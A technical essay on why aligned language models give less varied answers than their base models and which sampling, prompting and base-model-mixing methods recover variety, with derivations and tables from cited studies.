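Jiang and colleagues varied the sampling settings. They gave each model 100 open-ended prompts, collected 50 answers per prompt and averaged the similarity of all pairs of answers. At a temperature of 1 with top-p 0.9, this average was above 0.8 for 79% of model-prompt combinations. They describe this setting as maximally aggressive sampling, arguing that higher temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. But top-p 0.9 can discard nearly a tenth of the probability at every step, so it is more restrictive than sampling from the model's own distribution.

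They then switched to min-p 0.1 at a temperature of 2 and report that 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They take this as a sign that the models' variety has collapsed, although even answers with different ideas on the same prompt typically reach about 0.7. They give the first result as a share of prompts and the second as a share of pairs, but the captions of the two charts suggest that both show the same quantity. If so, the new setting lowered the share above 0.8 from 79% to 61%, a real but modest improvement.

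Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result doesn't support the claim they quote from *Artificial Hivemind*, that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". They point out that the failure of one sampler, min-p, doesn't rule out other samplers or other changes a user can make at inference, such as changing the prompt. The experiments also didn't test any change in training, so they provided no evidence that training would work better. Finally, their reanalysis of the published ratings suggests that min-p doesn't increase diversity in the first place, in which case its disappointing result means little.

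The objection is logically sound. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* also makes a milder claim, calling decoding strategies an important part of the solution and training "another crucial component", because good defaults would spare users from configuring anything. That is a reasonable case for better training even if some inference-time methods work.

In their own experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues reworded a request for a metaphor in five ways, for example by asking the model to avoid what most language models would write, and tested 15 models on 12 topics. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the share they could not classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could be due to chance. They did not check whether quality held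 up. The experiment shows that a user can weaken a dominant idea without retraining the model, but not that doing so produces many new ideas.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument also depends on the model having other ideas to bring out. They reason that if a model's answers contained only two ideas, only a change to the model could add a third. The older answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them contain more than two. The river appears in 90% of those answers, a thief in 4.5%, and dozens of other comparisons less often. But these are totals over 43 models, and many of the comparisons come from one model that wrote long lists. Schaeffer and colleagues say they did not test whether each model has such a minority of its own. The thief could appear in the pooled answers even if 40 of the 43 models would never write about one, so someone who uses a single model has to sample that model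 to find out whether it gives these rarer answers.

### Matching the base model's entropy

Comparing an aligned model with its base model at the same temperature doesn't separate two possible causes of lower variety. The aligned model may have lost ideas, or it may still have them in roughly the right proportions but put too much probability on its top choice. A higher temperature can help with the second problem, but it cannot do much for ideas that have almost no probability.

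With 16 attempts per problem, every Olmo 3 model that Karouzos and colleagues tested solved between 94% and 97% of the GSM8K maths problems at least once, even though the base model got only 56% right on the first attempt. They also cite Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that base models overtake models trained with verifiable rewards when both get many attempts. The trained models could fall behind because they no longer produce some solutions, or because their repeated attempts are too alike at the chosen temperature.

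A user with access to both sets of weights can separate these explanations by giving the two models the same amount of randomness:

1. Generate a batch with the base model at a temperature of 1 without truncation, and record the average entropy of its next-token distributions.
2. Generate batches with the aligned model at increasing temperatures until its average entropy is the same.
3. Compare the number of acceptable ideas in equally large batches. For maths or code, compare the share of problems that each model solves at least once.

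If the aligned model now produces as many ideas as its base model at the same entropy, it was mainly too confident, and raising the temperature is a remedy. If it still produces fewer, the extra randomness has gone into wording or errors, and no single temperature will distribute it as the base model did.

At a high temperature, much of the aligned model's entropy can come from junk tokens, and a low count would then reflect the sampler rather than the model. To check for this, the user can repeat the second step with min-p 0.05, applied before temperature, and count again. The aligned model may then be unable to reach the base model's entropy, because min-p leaves only one token at many steps. In that case, the user can instead compare the two models at the highest temperature that still gives acceptable answers. If the aligned model shows less variety than the base model both with and without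 min-p, changing the sampler settings is unlikely to recover the missing ideas.

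## What reweighting can and cannot restore

Testing the claim that decoding cannot undo alignment requires a definition of "undo". In a strict sense, a sampler undoes alignment if some setting, applied to the aligned model alone, gives every acceptable answer the probability it had before alignment. In a looser sense, the sampler only has to restore the same amount of variety, whichever answers supply it, so it can meet this definition without meeting the strict one. Karouzos and colleagues conclude from measurements of variety that changes at inference alone cannot fix diversity collapse, so their evidence bears on the looser sense.

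### What reward training aims for

Training on rewards with a drift penalty adjusts the probabilities π(y) of whole answers to maximise

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here r is the reward and π₀ the starting model. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β is the weight of that penalty. (The formula in the first section used β for the reciprocal of this weight, so there a large β meant a weak penalty.)

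*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to one, so the derivation adds λ(Σ π(y) − 1) to the objective and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β (ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, so the best distribution is

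π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Sampling whole answers at temperature T raises both factors to the power 1/T:

π*(y)^(1/T) ∝ π₀(y)^(1/T) · exp(r(y) / (βT))

A higher temperature therefore weakens the reward's influence, but it also shrinks the gaps between answers' log-probabilities in the starting model, π₀, by the same factor. It can restore π₀ only if the reward gaps between answers are proportional to those log-probability gaps.

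The starting model has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so even a perfect reversal of reward training would not recover the base model. In the Think line of Olmo 3, most of the variety was lost before any reward training began. The formula also describes the ideal end point of training with a KL penalty, so it does not apply to Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, which used none.

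### Two ways to change four answers

Suppose the starting model assigns probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to four equally acceptable answers. One kind of alignment raises each probability to the fourth power and rescales. Another multiplies only the third answer's probability by 20 and rescales.

| Answer | Start | Fourth power | Then T = 4 | Third × 20 | Then T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
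| First | 40% | 72.3% | 40% | 8.3% | 22.6% |
| Second | 30% | 22.9% | 30% | 6.3% | 21.1% |
| Third | 20% | 4.5% | 20% | 83.3% | 40.3% |
| Fourth | 10% | 0.3% | 10% | 2.1% | 16.0% |
| Effective number | 3.6 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 |

A temperature of 4 takes fourth roots, so it reverses the first change exactly. No temperature reverses the second change, because the third answer remains the most likely at every setting. The probabilities come closest to their starting values, measured by the sum of the four absolute differences, as the temperature approaches infinity and each answer approaches 25%.

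The last row shows why the two senses of "undo" matter. In the second case, a temperature of 4 produces slightly more variety than the starting model had, but the order of the answers is wrong. This would satisfy someone collecting ideas but mislead someone who wants to know how often the original model favoured each answer.

A user with access to both models can find out which case is closer to the truth by having both compute the log-probability of the same acceptable answers and plotting one set against the other. In the first case, the points lie on a straight line with a slope of 4, which is also the temperature needed. In the second, the best-fit line explains only 8% of the variation in the aligned model's log-probabilities. The answers should be about the same length, because longer texts have lower probabilities under both models and this alone can produce a line.

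### A preference for the familiar

There is a reason to expect some of the first kind of change. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who compare answers tend to favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. Leaving out a noise term, they model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π₀(y)

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

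π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y) / β)

The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so it drops out when comparing them. Among these answers, training has raised the starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is the fourth power if α = 3β. Zhang and colleagues note that this behaves like temperature scaling. If their model is right and the answers are equally useful, applying a temperature of 1 + α/β to whole answers would restore the starting distribution among them.

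They looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a set of answers with human ratings. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability also tended to get a higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and neither result is plausibly due to chance.

These estimates are not enough to determine the temperature needed. Zhang and colleagues used log-likelihoods per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which for 100 tokens is 100 times as large. If α is 0.57 per token, the exponent for a 100-token answer is 1 + 0.57/(100β), which is 1.06 if β is 0.1 and 6.7 if β is 0.001. The exponent also depends on length, so no single temperature could suit both short and long answers.

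### When small reward gaps decide

Exact ties are rare if a reward model scores answers on a continuous scale. How close to a tie two answers have to be depends on β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the ratio of two answers under the optimum, which needs no rescaling:

ln(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = ln(π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

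At β = 0.001, which they describe as a common value, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as one that started out equally likely. A gap of only 0.003 produces the factor of 20 in the second worked case. Reducing odds of 10⁴³ to ten to one would take a temperature of about 43, and ordinary text becomes incoherent well below that.

If a program gives every correct answer a reward of 1, by contrast, the reward term cancels between them. A solution that was 15 times as likely as another correct one in the starting model is still 15 times as likely in the target, whatever the value of β. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, since the rare solution never catches up. Their title covers both this failure to create variety and a loss of it. But in this case training has not removed any variety among correct answers, so there is none to restore.

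In another of their examples, a rare answer has a reward of 1.0, and a common answer, about 6.7 times as likely before alignment, has a reward of 0.75. The two are equally likely in the target at β = 0.132. At β = 0.15, the common answer is still 1.3 times as likely as the rare one. Alignment has made the pair more even, and a temperature of 0.12 would restore the original ratio. At β = 0.1, the rare answer is more likely, and no temperature can reverse the order.

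Their remedy changes the reward. For every answer y that passes a quality threshold, they use

R(z) + β (ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y))

as its reward, where z is the good answer that the starting model finds most likely and R(z) is its original reward. Substituting this into the optimum cancels π₀(y), so all good answers end up with the same probability. The correction requires the starting model's probabilities, which someone sampling only the aligned model does not have.

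Researchers disagree about whether the target causes the loss of variety. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss to the form of KL divergence that reinforcement learning implicitly minimises, which leads a model to concentrate on some likely regions of the target and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues counter this general idea by arguing that a sufficiently flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either form. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximising average reward, with the KL penalty only counteracting it. If training does not reach its ideal target, the formula is only a guide to how a real model has changed.

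### Why token temperature falls short

The discussion so far has applied temperature to whole answers, but a sampler applies it to one token at a time. As a result, the sampler's temperature setting fails to restore the original distribution even when alignment has only sharpened it.

Suppose a model starts with opening A or opening B, each with probability 0.5. A has one continuation and B has ten equally likely ones, so each answer that starts with B has a probability of 0.05. If alignment squares the probabilities of whole answers, A's weight becomes 0.25, while the ten B answers have 0.0025 each, or 0.025 in total. After rescaling so that the weights sum to 1, A has a probability of about 0.91.

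A temperature of 2 on whole answers would undo the squaring. Applied to each token, it reduces the odds of A against B from 10 to 1 to 3.2 to 1, so A still has a 76% chance. B's ten continuations remain equally likely. A higher token temperature would bring A closer to 50%, but A would remain more likely than B at any finite temperature, and in a real text the higher temperature would also make poor choices more likely at other tokens.

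Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the exact size of the gap. Raising whole-answer probabilities to the power α gives a next token a the weight

p(a)^α · Σ q_a(s)^α

where p(a) is the token's ordinary probability and q_a(s) the probability of each possible ending s after it. Token temperature supplies only the first factor. The second depends on how varied the endings are, which they express through Rényi entropy:

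H_α(q) = ln(Σ q(s)^α) / (1 − α)

For two tokens a and b, the odds under the whole-answer version equal the odds under token temperature multiplied by

exp((1 − α)(H_α(q_a) − H_α(q_b)))

With α = 2, A's single ending has an entropy of 0 and B's ten endings have an entropy of ln 10, so the factor is 10, the same advantage that squaring gave A. Tomihari and Sato state the result for α above 1, but the same algebra holds for values between 0 and 1, which flatten the distribution. At α = 0.5, the factor is about 0.32, and token temperature omits it in the example. A sampler cannot compute the factor from the current next-token distribution because it depends on text the model has not written yet.

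### Sampling from powers of whole answers

A sampler can approximate the missing factor by writing complete drafts and comparing them. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, do this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose total weight is unknown. Given a draft, their sampler picks a random position, keeps the text before it and has the model rewrite the rest. It then accepts the new draft with probability

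min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · q(new | old)])

where q is the probability of proposing one draft from the other. Over enough steps, each draft turns up in proportion to p^α. To keep the search manageable, they build the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and make ten attempts at revision after adding each block.

They used α = 4 on base models to see how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning they could get without training. These are the percentages of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved with one final answer each:

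| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH-500, a low token temperature alone provided about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and power sampling provided 87%. This suggests that much of what training contributed was sharpening, which reweighting might reverse. But training did more than raise the base model's probabilities to the fourth power, because its answers were distributed differently from those of power sampling despite similar accuracy. The trained model's answers clustered where the base model's probabilities were highest, while those from power sampling were more spread out. With many attempts per problem, power sampling also matched the base model's share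 of problems solved at least once, while the trained model fell behind.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), by another team, reports much weaker results for the same sampler, with the same α and number of steps, using Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME problems. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the sampler solved 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 and less than greedy decoding's 11.1%. On the 30 from 2025, it solved 13.8%, against 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for greedy decoding. Across AIME, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition doubled. A variant that revised text only at selected positions solved 24.2% of problems at least once in 16 attempts, against 30.0% for ordinary sampling, so the method does not always preserve variety.

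A follow-up with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), restarts drafts where the model is uncertain instead of at random positions, and reports better results than the original. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also concentrates revisions on uncertain positions, to save computation. The computation required is an obstacle, since Karan and Du's version generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

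All these experiments sharpen a distribution. A user who wants variety would have to do the opposite and run the algorithm on an aligned model with α below 1. In the example with A and B, suppose α is 0.5 and each revision rewrites the whole answer using the model's ordinary probabilities. The acceptance rule simplifies to the square root of p(old)/p(new), capped at 1. From A, the model proposes a B answer 9% of the time, and the sampler always accepts it. From a B answer, the model proposes A 91% of the time, but the sampler accepts only one in ten of these proposals. The sampler is therefore equally likely to switch from A to B as from B to A, so it spends half its time on each opening, as the original model did.

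Flattening a whole vocabulary this way would ruin the output, however. Taking the square root of every probability favours texts that are numerous and individually unlikely, and nonsensical texts vastly outnumber sensible ones. The sampler would need a filter that admits only acceptable drafts. The method would then amount to generating many answers and keeping the less likely ones more often, which a user can do without the algorithm.

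### How a higher temperature can reduce coverage

Verine and colleagues explain why token temperature can lower recall, the share of a reference distribution that the model covers. Let Z be the largest gap between any two logits. At temperature t, no token can be more than e^(Z/t) times as likely as another. The least likely of V tokens has a probability of at most 1/V, so no token can exceed e^(Z/t)/V. For a text of L tokens, the limit is this number to the power L. Multiplying by the number of acceptable texts limits the share of output that can be acceptable:

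precision ≤ (acceptable texts / V^L) · e^(ZL/t)

Their bound on recall is the same expression divided by λ, the tolerance in their definition.

As the temperature rises, the exponential approaches 1 and the bound on precision approaches the tiny fraction of all possible texts that make sense. Suppose that one token in a thousand is acceptable at each of ten positions and Z is 20. At a temperature of 1, the bound is far above 100% and therefore uninformative. It falls to 9% at a temperature of 3 and to about five in a billion at 4. The theorem proves that precision eventually collapses, but not at what temperature the collapse starts.

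To study the lower temperatures, they analysed an artificial model with two flaws. At one position it gives too little probability to some acceptable tokens, and at another it gives a little to unacceptable ones. A higher temperature reduces the first flaw but worsens the second. In this example, with numbers chosen for illustration, the first position gives 90% of the probability to a common word and 10% to a rare but equally good one. At every risky position, 100 good tokens split 99.9% of the probability and 50,000 junk tokens split the remaining 0.1%. The last two columns give the share of texts that use the rare word and contain no junk.

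| Temperature | Probability of the rare word | One risky position | Ten risky positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| 1.2 | 14% | 13.7% | 12.6% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 17.4% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 25% | 14.6% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 32% | 4.4% | almost 0 |

Usable coverage rises to a peak, then falls below its starting level. As the number of risky positions in a text increases, the peak comes earlier and the gain gets smaller.

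Verine and colleagues found the same curve when they trained a model to write two-digit multiplications modulo 97, with some digits deliberately made rare in the training data. Recall rose with temperature, then dropped to zero. On stories and programming contest problems, recall hardly rose before falling. For the programming problems, they defined recall as the share solved within 100 attempts minus the share solved in one. That difference can grow just because single attempts get worse, so it measures coverage imperfectly, though this flaw would tend to make high temperatures look better.

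Karouzos and colleagues cite this work as showing that temperature cannot recover variety lost in training. That claim goes further than the theorem, which does not compare a model before and after alignment. The theorem also assumes that every token stays available. If a user truncates first and then raises the temperature, V becomes the number of tokens kept, and the bound is much weaker. The result is a strong argument against relying on temperature alone, but it does not rule out combining settings.

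Verine and colleagues propose training for recall and then lowering the temperature to regain precision. On stories, one of their training objectives raised the recall of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model from 8.9% to 12.6% with almost no loss of precision. On a larger Llama model, recall rose from 4.4% to 26.9%, but precision fell from 83.3% to 57.1%. They also found the new objectives less stable than ordinary training.

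### Three meanings of "cannot"

If "the sampler cannot produce this answer" means that the answer has zero probability, it is hardly ever true, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero unless the computer rounds a tiny number down to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives every option some probability if the starting model did, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same formula and conclude that training is designed to collapse. The two results are mathematically consistent, because an answer that is 10⁴³ times less likely than another still has a probability above zero. Exact zeros usually come from truncation, which the user can switch off.

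More often, the answer is too rare to find with the available computation. An answer with a probability of one in a million takes about three million draws to find with 95% certainty. A researcher can run thousands of attempts overnight, but a chat service cannot do so for every reply. Whole-answer flattening does not reduce the number of draws needed if its drafts come from the model's ordinary probabilities. With α = 0.5, a one-in-a-million answer would take up about a thousandth of the sampler's time, but only because the sampler would stay on it for about a thousand steps after taking about a million proposals to find it. Finding it sooner requires a different way of proposing drafts, such as a higher token temperature or another prompt.

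The third meaning is that the aligned model's probabilities do not contain the information needed to recover the original ones. Take the second worked case, where the aligned probabilities are 8.3%, 6.3%, 83.3% and 2.1%. They could have come from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% with a large reward for the third answer. They could also have come from four equal probabilities with different rewards, or from a model that favoured the third answer from the start and that training left unchanged. In general, for any starting distribution that gives every answer some probability, the reward

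r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / π₀(y))

leads exactly to the aligned distribution. No sampling rule that uses only π* can tell these histories apart, however much computation it has. This is the sense in which decoding cannot undo alignment, and it holds only for the strict goal of restoring the earlier distribution.

Access to the starting model removes this obstacle, because one can then sample from it directly or combine the two models as in classifier-free guidance. Weighting them as π*^g · π₀^(1 − g) gives π₀ · exp(g·r/β), which weakens the reward's effect without flattening the starting model's preferences. In the second worked case, g = 0.5 lowers the third answer from 83% to 53% and keeps the other three in their original proportions of 4 to 3 to 1. Applying this weighting token by token is only an approximation, for the same reason that token temperature is.

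A user who only wants more variety doesn't need to know how common each idea was before alignment. They can generate a large batch and discard repeated ideas, which works as long as the alternatives appear at all.

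## What to do when sampling settings are not enough

When the missing ideas are too rare for any sampler setting to bring out, the user has to change something else. Anyone can rewrite the prompt or collect more answers. People who run an open-weight model can combine it with its base model, and developers can change the training. It makes sense to try these in that order because the later ones need more access.

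### Rewording the request

Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much rewording a prompt can vary a model's output. They gave 15 models five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, on 12 topics. One rewording asked for inspiration from an unexpected domain, and another told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery.

One of their measures, effective rank, estimates how many independent directions the embeddings of a batch spread over. Like the Vendi score, it is the exponential of the entropy of a set of eigenvalues, but it takes them from the covariance matrix, which records how the answers vary around their average. The poet wording worked best, raising the effective rank of all the models' answers together from 43.7 to 120.2. For someone who uses one model, the relevant figure is the average within a single model, which rose only from 17.4 to 28.9. Longer answers don't explain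 the gain, since the poet wording produced the shortest ones.

The small rise in the number of ideas could be due to chance, and nobody assessed the quality of the answers. Part of the discrepancy may come from effective rank, which ignores how large the differences between answers are. The calculation divides the eigenvalues by their total, so shrinking every difference to a tenth would leave the score unchanged. Under the default wording, metaphors about time were the most alike of the 12 topics within each model, yet they were among the most varied by effective rank. Answers that all compare time to a river can still differ slightly in many directions.

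Trying a new wording is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort. But the user should count the ideas before and after, because an embedding score can nearly triple without many new ideas.

### Showing the model its earlier answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared rewording with a stronger method. Its benchmark has 100 prompts written by the researchers and 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. Ruan and colleagues later used it to test G2. Two answers count as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new names doesn't count. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 different answers in ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8.

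On the 100 prompts of their own, they collected eight answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro in four ways:

- repeating the same prompt;
- paraphrasing the prompt each time;
- adding a system prompt that asks for unique answers;
- keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one.

Paraphrases and the system prompt helped only a little. With the earlier answers in context, all three models gave answers about as varied as those of eight people who answered the same prompts. Those eight were the researchers themselves, all from one institution, so a more mixed group would probably give more varied answers.

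The effect on quality is less clear. Ruan and colleagues saw quality drop sharply when they used this method with Llama 3 8B. In the NoveltyBench test, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored higher than the human writers on a measure that combines variety and quality. Larger models may simply cope better, but the combined measure can also hide a loss of quality. For k answers it is

(1 − p) / (1 − p^k) · Σ p^(i − 1) · n_i · u_i

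where u_i is the quality of answer i on a scale from 1 to 10, n_i is 1 if the answer differs from all earlier ones and 0 otherwise, and p is the chance that the user asks for another answer, which they set to 0.8. Suppose a model gives eight answers of quality 8, but only the first and third are new. It scores 3.2. Eight different answers of quality 5 score 5.0, although each one is much worse. Anyone who shows a model its earlier answers should therefore rate the later ones separately. The method is also slow, because each answer has to wait for the previous one.

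A smaller model from the same family is another option. The two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 gave 5.7 different answers in ten, compared with 3.0 for the 27-billion version, and had the best combined score of all 20 models. The even smaller Llama 3.2 1B gave more different answers than any other model, 6.7 in ten, but its combined score was lower than GPT-4o's. All of these models are now old, so a user would have to repeat the comparison with current ones.

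### Asking for a list with probabilities

In Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks the model for several answers in one request, each with a probability. VentureBeat quotes a one-line version: "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities, sampled from the full distribution." The user then draws one answer from the list according to the stated probabilities. Zhang and colleagues report 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing as with a direct request, with no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

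Asking for a list seems to matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers, on simple questions with many answers. The table gives percent coverage after up to 100 answers.

| Model and place of the instruction | List only | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, prompt | 92.4 | 93.8 |
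| Llama 8B, system prompt | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompt | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o, system prompt | 76.3 | 77.6 |

Adding probabilities helped in three cases and hurt in one, and the instruction's position often made a bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with requests for a single answer, so this comparison does not contradict the gains they report.

Asking for a list works much like showing the model its earlier answers, since the model writes each item with the previous ones in its context. Separate lists can repeat each other because the model writes each one without the others in its context. In the metaphor experiment, 116 of the models' 132 lists included time as a sculptor. Someone who needs fifty ideas is therefore better off asking for one long list, or pasting the earlier lists into each new request, than asking for ten separate lists of five.

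The final draw should come from a program, not the model. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) is about models that fail at this step. One of its corrective prompts states that the model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. A program can also draw evenly instead of following the stated probabilities. If five answers have stated probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, drawing evenly raises the effective number of answers from 3.9 to 5. Another prompting method, String Seed of Thought, uses random strings as a source of randomness, according to *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026).

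### Drawing many answers and discarding repeats

The most dependable method is to sample many answers from the same model with the same prompt. If 85% of answers use a river metaphor and three other metaphors appear in 5% each, ten answers will contain 2.2 different metaphors on average, fifty will contain 3.8, and a hundred will contain nearly four. Each answer is as good as the model's usual output, and the answers can be generated in parallel. The method suits alternatives that appear in at least a few percent of answers. If the other three metaphors appeared in only 0.03% each, a hundred answers would usually contain only the river.

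Someone who wants long texts can save most of the cost by first requesting only a one-sentence premise each time, then removing repeats and having the model write out the remaining premises.

Automatically removing duplicates can also discard new ideas. NoveltyBench compares each new answer with one random member of every existing group and adds it to the first group that matches. Its classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of the test pairs. If a classifier wrongly matched a fifth of all different pairs, a new idea compared with five existing groups would have a 33% chance of being recognised as new. The risk of losing good ideas grows with the list, so it is worth reading some of the discarded answers.

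### Mixing the aligned model with its base model

People who run an aligned model themselves can start by removing its chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) gave five open models the first 20 tokens of stories to continue. The aligned models wrote more varied stories, with better quality scores, when the prompt was plain text than when it used the chat template.

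Adding the base model makes a larger change possible. As the previous section showed, mixing the two models weakens the effect of the reward r without changing the base model's own preferences. With a mixing weight w between 0 and 1, and β as the weight of the drift penalty, the result is

aligned^(1 − w) · base^w ∝ [base · exp(r/β)]^(1 − w) · base^w = base · exp((1 − w) · r/β)

This is the distribution that training would have aimed for with a penalty weight of β/(1 − w). Researchers introduced this idea in 2024 as decoding-time realignment, which lets developers try different penalty weights without retraining the model for each one. "Base" here means the model just before reward training. Using a raw text predictor instead would also weaken the effects of supervised fine-tuning.

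The formula is exact for whole answers. A sampler has to apply it one token at a time, by adding (1 − w) times the aligned model's logits to w times the base model's. That is the guidance formula with g = 1 − w. The exact version would also multiply each token's weight by

Σ base(s)^w · aligned(s)^(1 − w)

where the sum runs over every possible ending s after that token. The sum is 1 if the two models agree about the endings and smaller if they don't. Say that after one opening the base model has ten equally likely endings, while the aligned model gives one of them 91% and the others 1% each. At w = 0.5 the sum is 0.59. Token-by-token mixing leaves this factor out, so it uses that opening more often than the exact version would. Someone who only wants variety may not mind, but the output no longer matches what a heavier penalty would have produced.

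The example below applies the mix to a single token. It also shows the ordinary average of the two models' probabilities, which is equivalent to tossing a coin to choose which model to sample from.

| Next token | Aligned | Base | Average | Mix, w = 0.5 | Mix after top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 90% | 30% | 60% | 74.5% | 80.4% |
| thief | 8% | 20% | 14% | 18.1% | 19.6% |
| glacier | 1.99% | 10% | 6% | 6.4% | 0 |
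| off-topic word | 0.01% | 40% | 20% | 0.9% | 0 |
| Effective number | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The average has the higher effective number, but it gives a fifth of its probability to a word that doesn't fit the request. The mix multiplies probabilities, so a token is likely only if neither model gives it a very low probability.

Peeperkorn and colleagues' version, conformative decoding, truncates the aligned model's distribution with top-p 0.95 and then mixes the surviving tokens with equal weights. On 53 story prompts, with 50 stories each, it significantly increased variety of both wording and meaning for four of the five models. Llama 3.1 8B showed no such gain, and its wording became slightly less varied. The method maintained precision, measured against human stories. They suggest raising the parameter γ for more diversity, but γ is the weight of the aligned model in their formula,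 so lowering it should increase diversity.

They describe the gains as modest and attribute this partly to truncating before mixing. If the aligned model gives "river" 97%, top-p 0.95 removes everything else before the base model has any influence. Mixing first increased diversity more in their early trials but often produced poor text. A compromise is to truncate the aligned model's distribution with a loose min-p, such as 0.01, and then mix. In the table, this would keep "glacier" but remove the off-topic word.

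### Switching between the two models

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents BACo, a method that takes each token from either a base model or an aligned model. BACo uses the aligned model wherever that model's most likely token is punctuation or formatting. Elsewhere, it uses the base model if the base model's top token has a probability below a threshold, and the aligned model otherwise. Raising the threshold means more tokens come from the base model. Other versions of BACo use different rules, but this one worked best.

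In their pilot experiment on everyday requests, the base version of Llama 3 8B gave an average of 8.1 different answers out of ten, with an average quality score of 1.3. The aligned version gave only 2.6 different answers but scored 7.6 for quality. They then varied each method's main setting, plotted variety against quality, and measured the area under the curve. The table gives this area, averaged over three sets of tasks and many pairs of variety and quality measures.

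| Method | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, different temperatures | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Aligned model, different temperatures | 0.269 | 0.104 |
| Nudging | 0.276 | 0.247 |
| BACo | 0.445 | 0.360 |

In Nudging, the base model writes and the aligned model supplies occasional words. Temperature varied the aligned model's wording a fair amount but its meaning only a little, while both two-model methods varied the meaning much more. Wang and colleagues also repeated the similarity test from *Artificial Hivemind* on Llama 3.1 70B. With BACo set to match min-p in quality, 15% of its answers fell below a similarity of 0.6, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for top-p.

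Most of the gain comes from the base model. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with a second aligned model, the area on NoveltyBench fell from 0.474 to 0.014. Choosing between the base and aligned models at random scored 0.451, so the careful switching rule adds less than the base model does, although random switching did poorly on one of the main measures of meaning.

These results are evidence against Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that inference alone cannot address diversity collapse. BACo produces more variety at the same quality without changing any weights. It works because the base model supplies information that the aligned model's output lacks.

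Four expert readers also preferred BACo. On NoveltyBench prompts, they found its batches more varied than the aligned model's in 79% of comparisons and rated their quality at 4.04 out of 5, against 2.83. This may overstate BACo's advantage in quality, because the aligned model's automatic score was 5.9 in this comparison, well below its 7.6 in the pilot, though the pilot used different prompts.

### What the base model costs

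Both methods keep two models in memory and process the text with both. Two models with eight billion parameters each need about 32 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, compared with 16 for the aligned model alone. The user also needs the base model's weights, which rules out most hosted models and any open model whose developer published only the aligned version.

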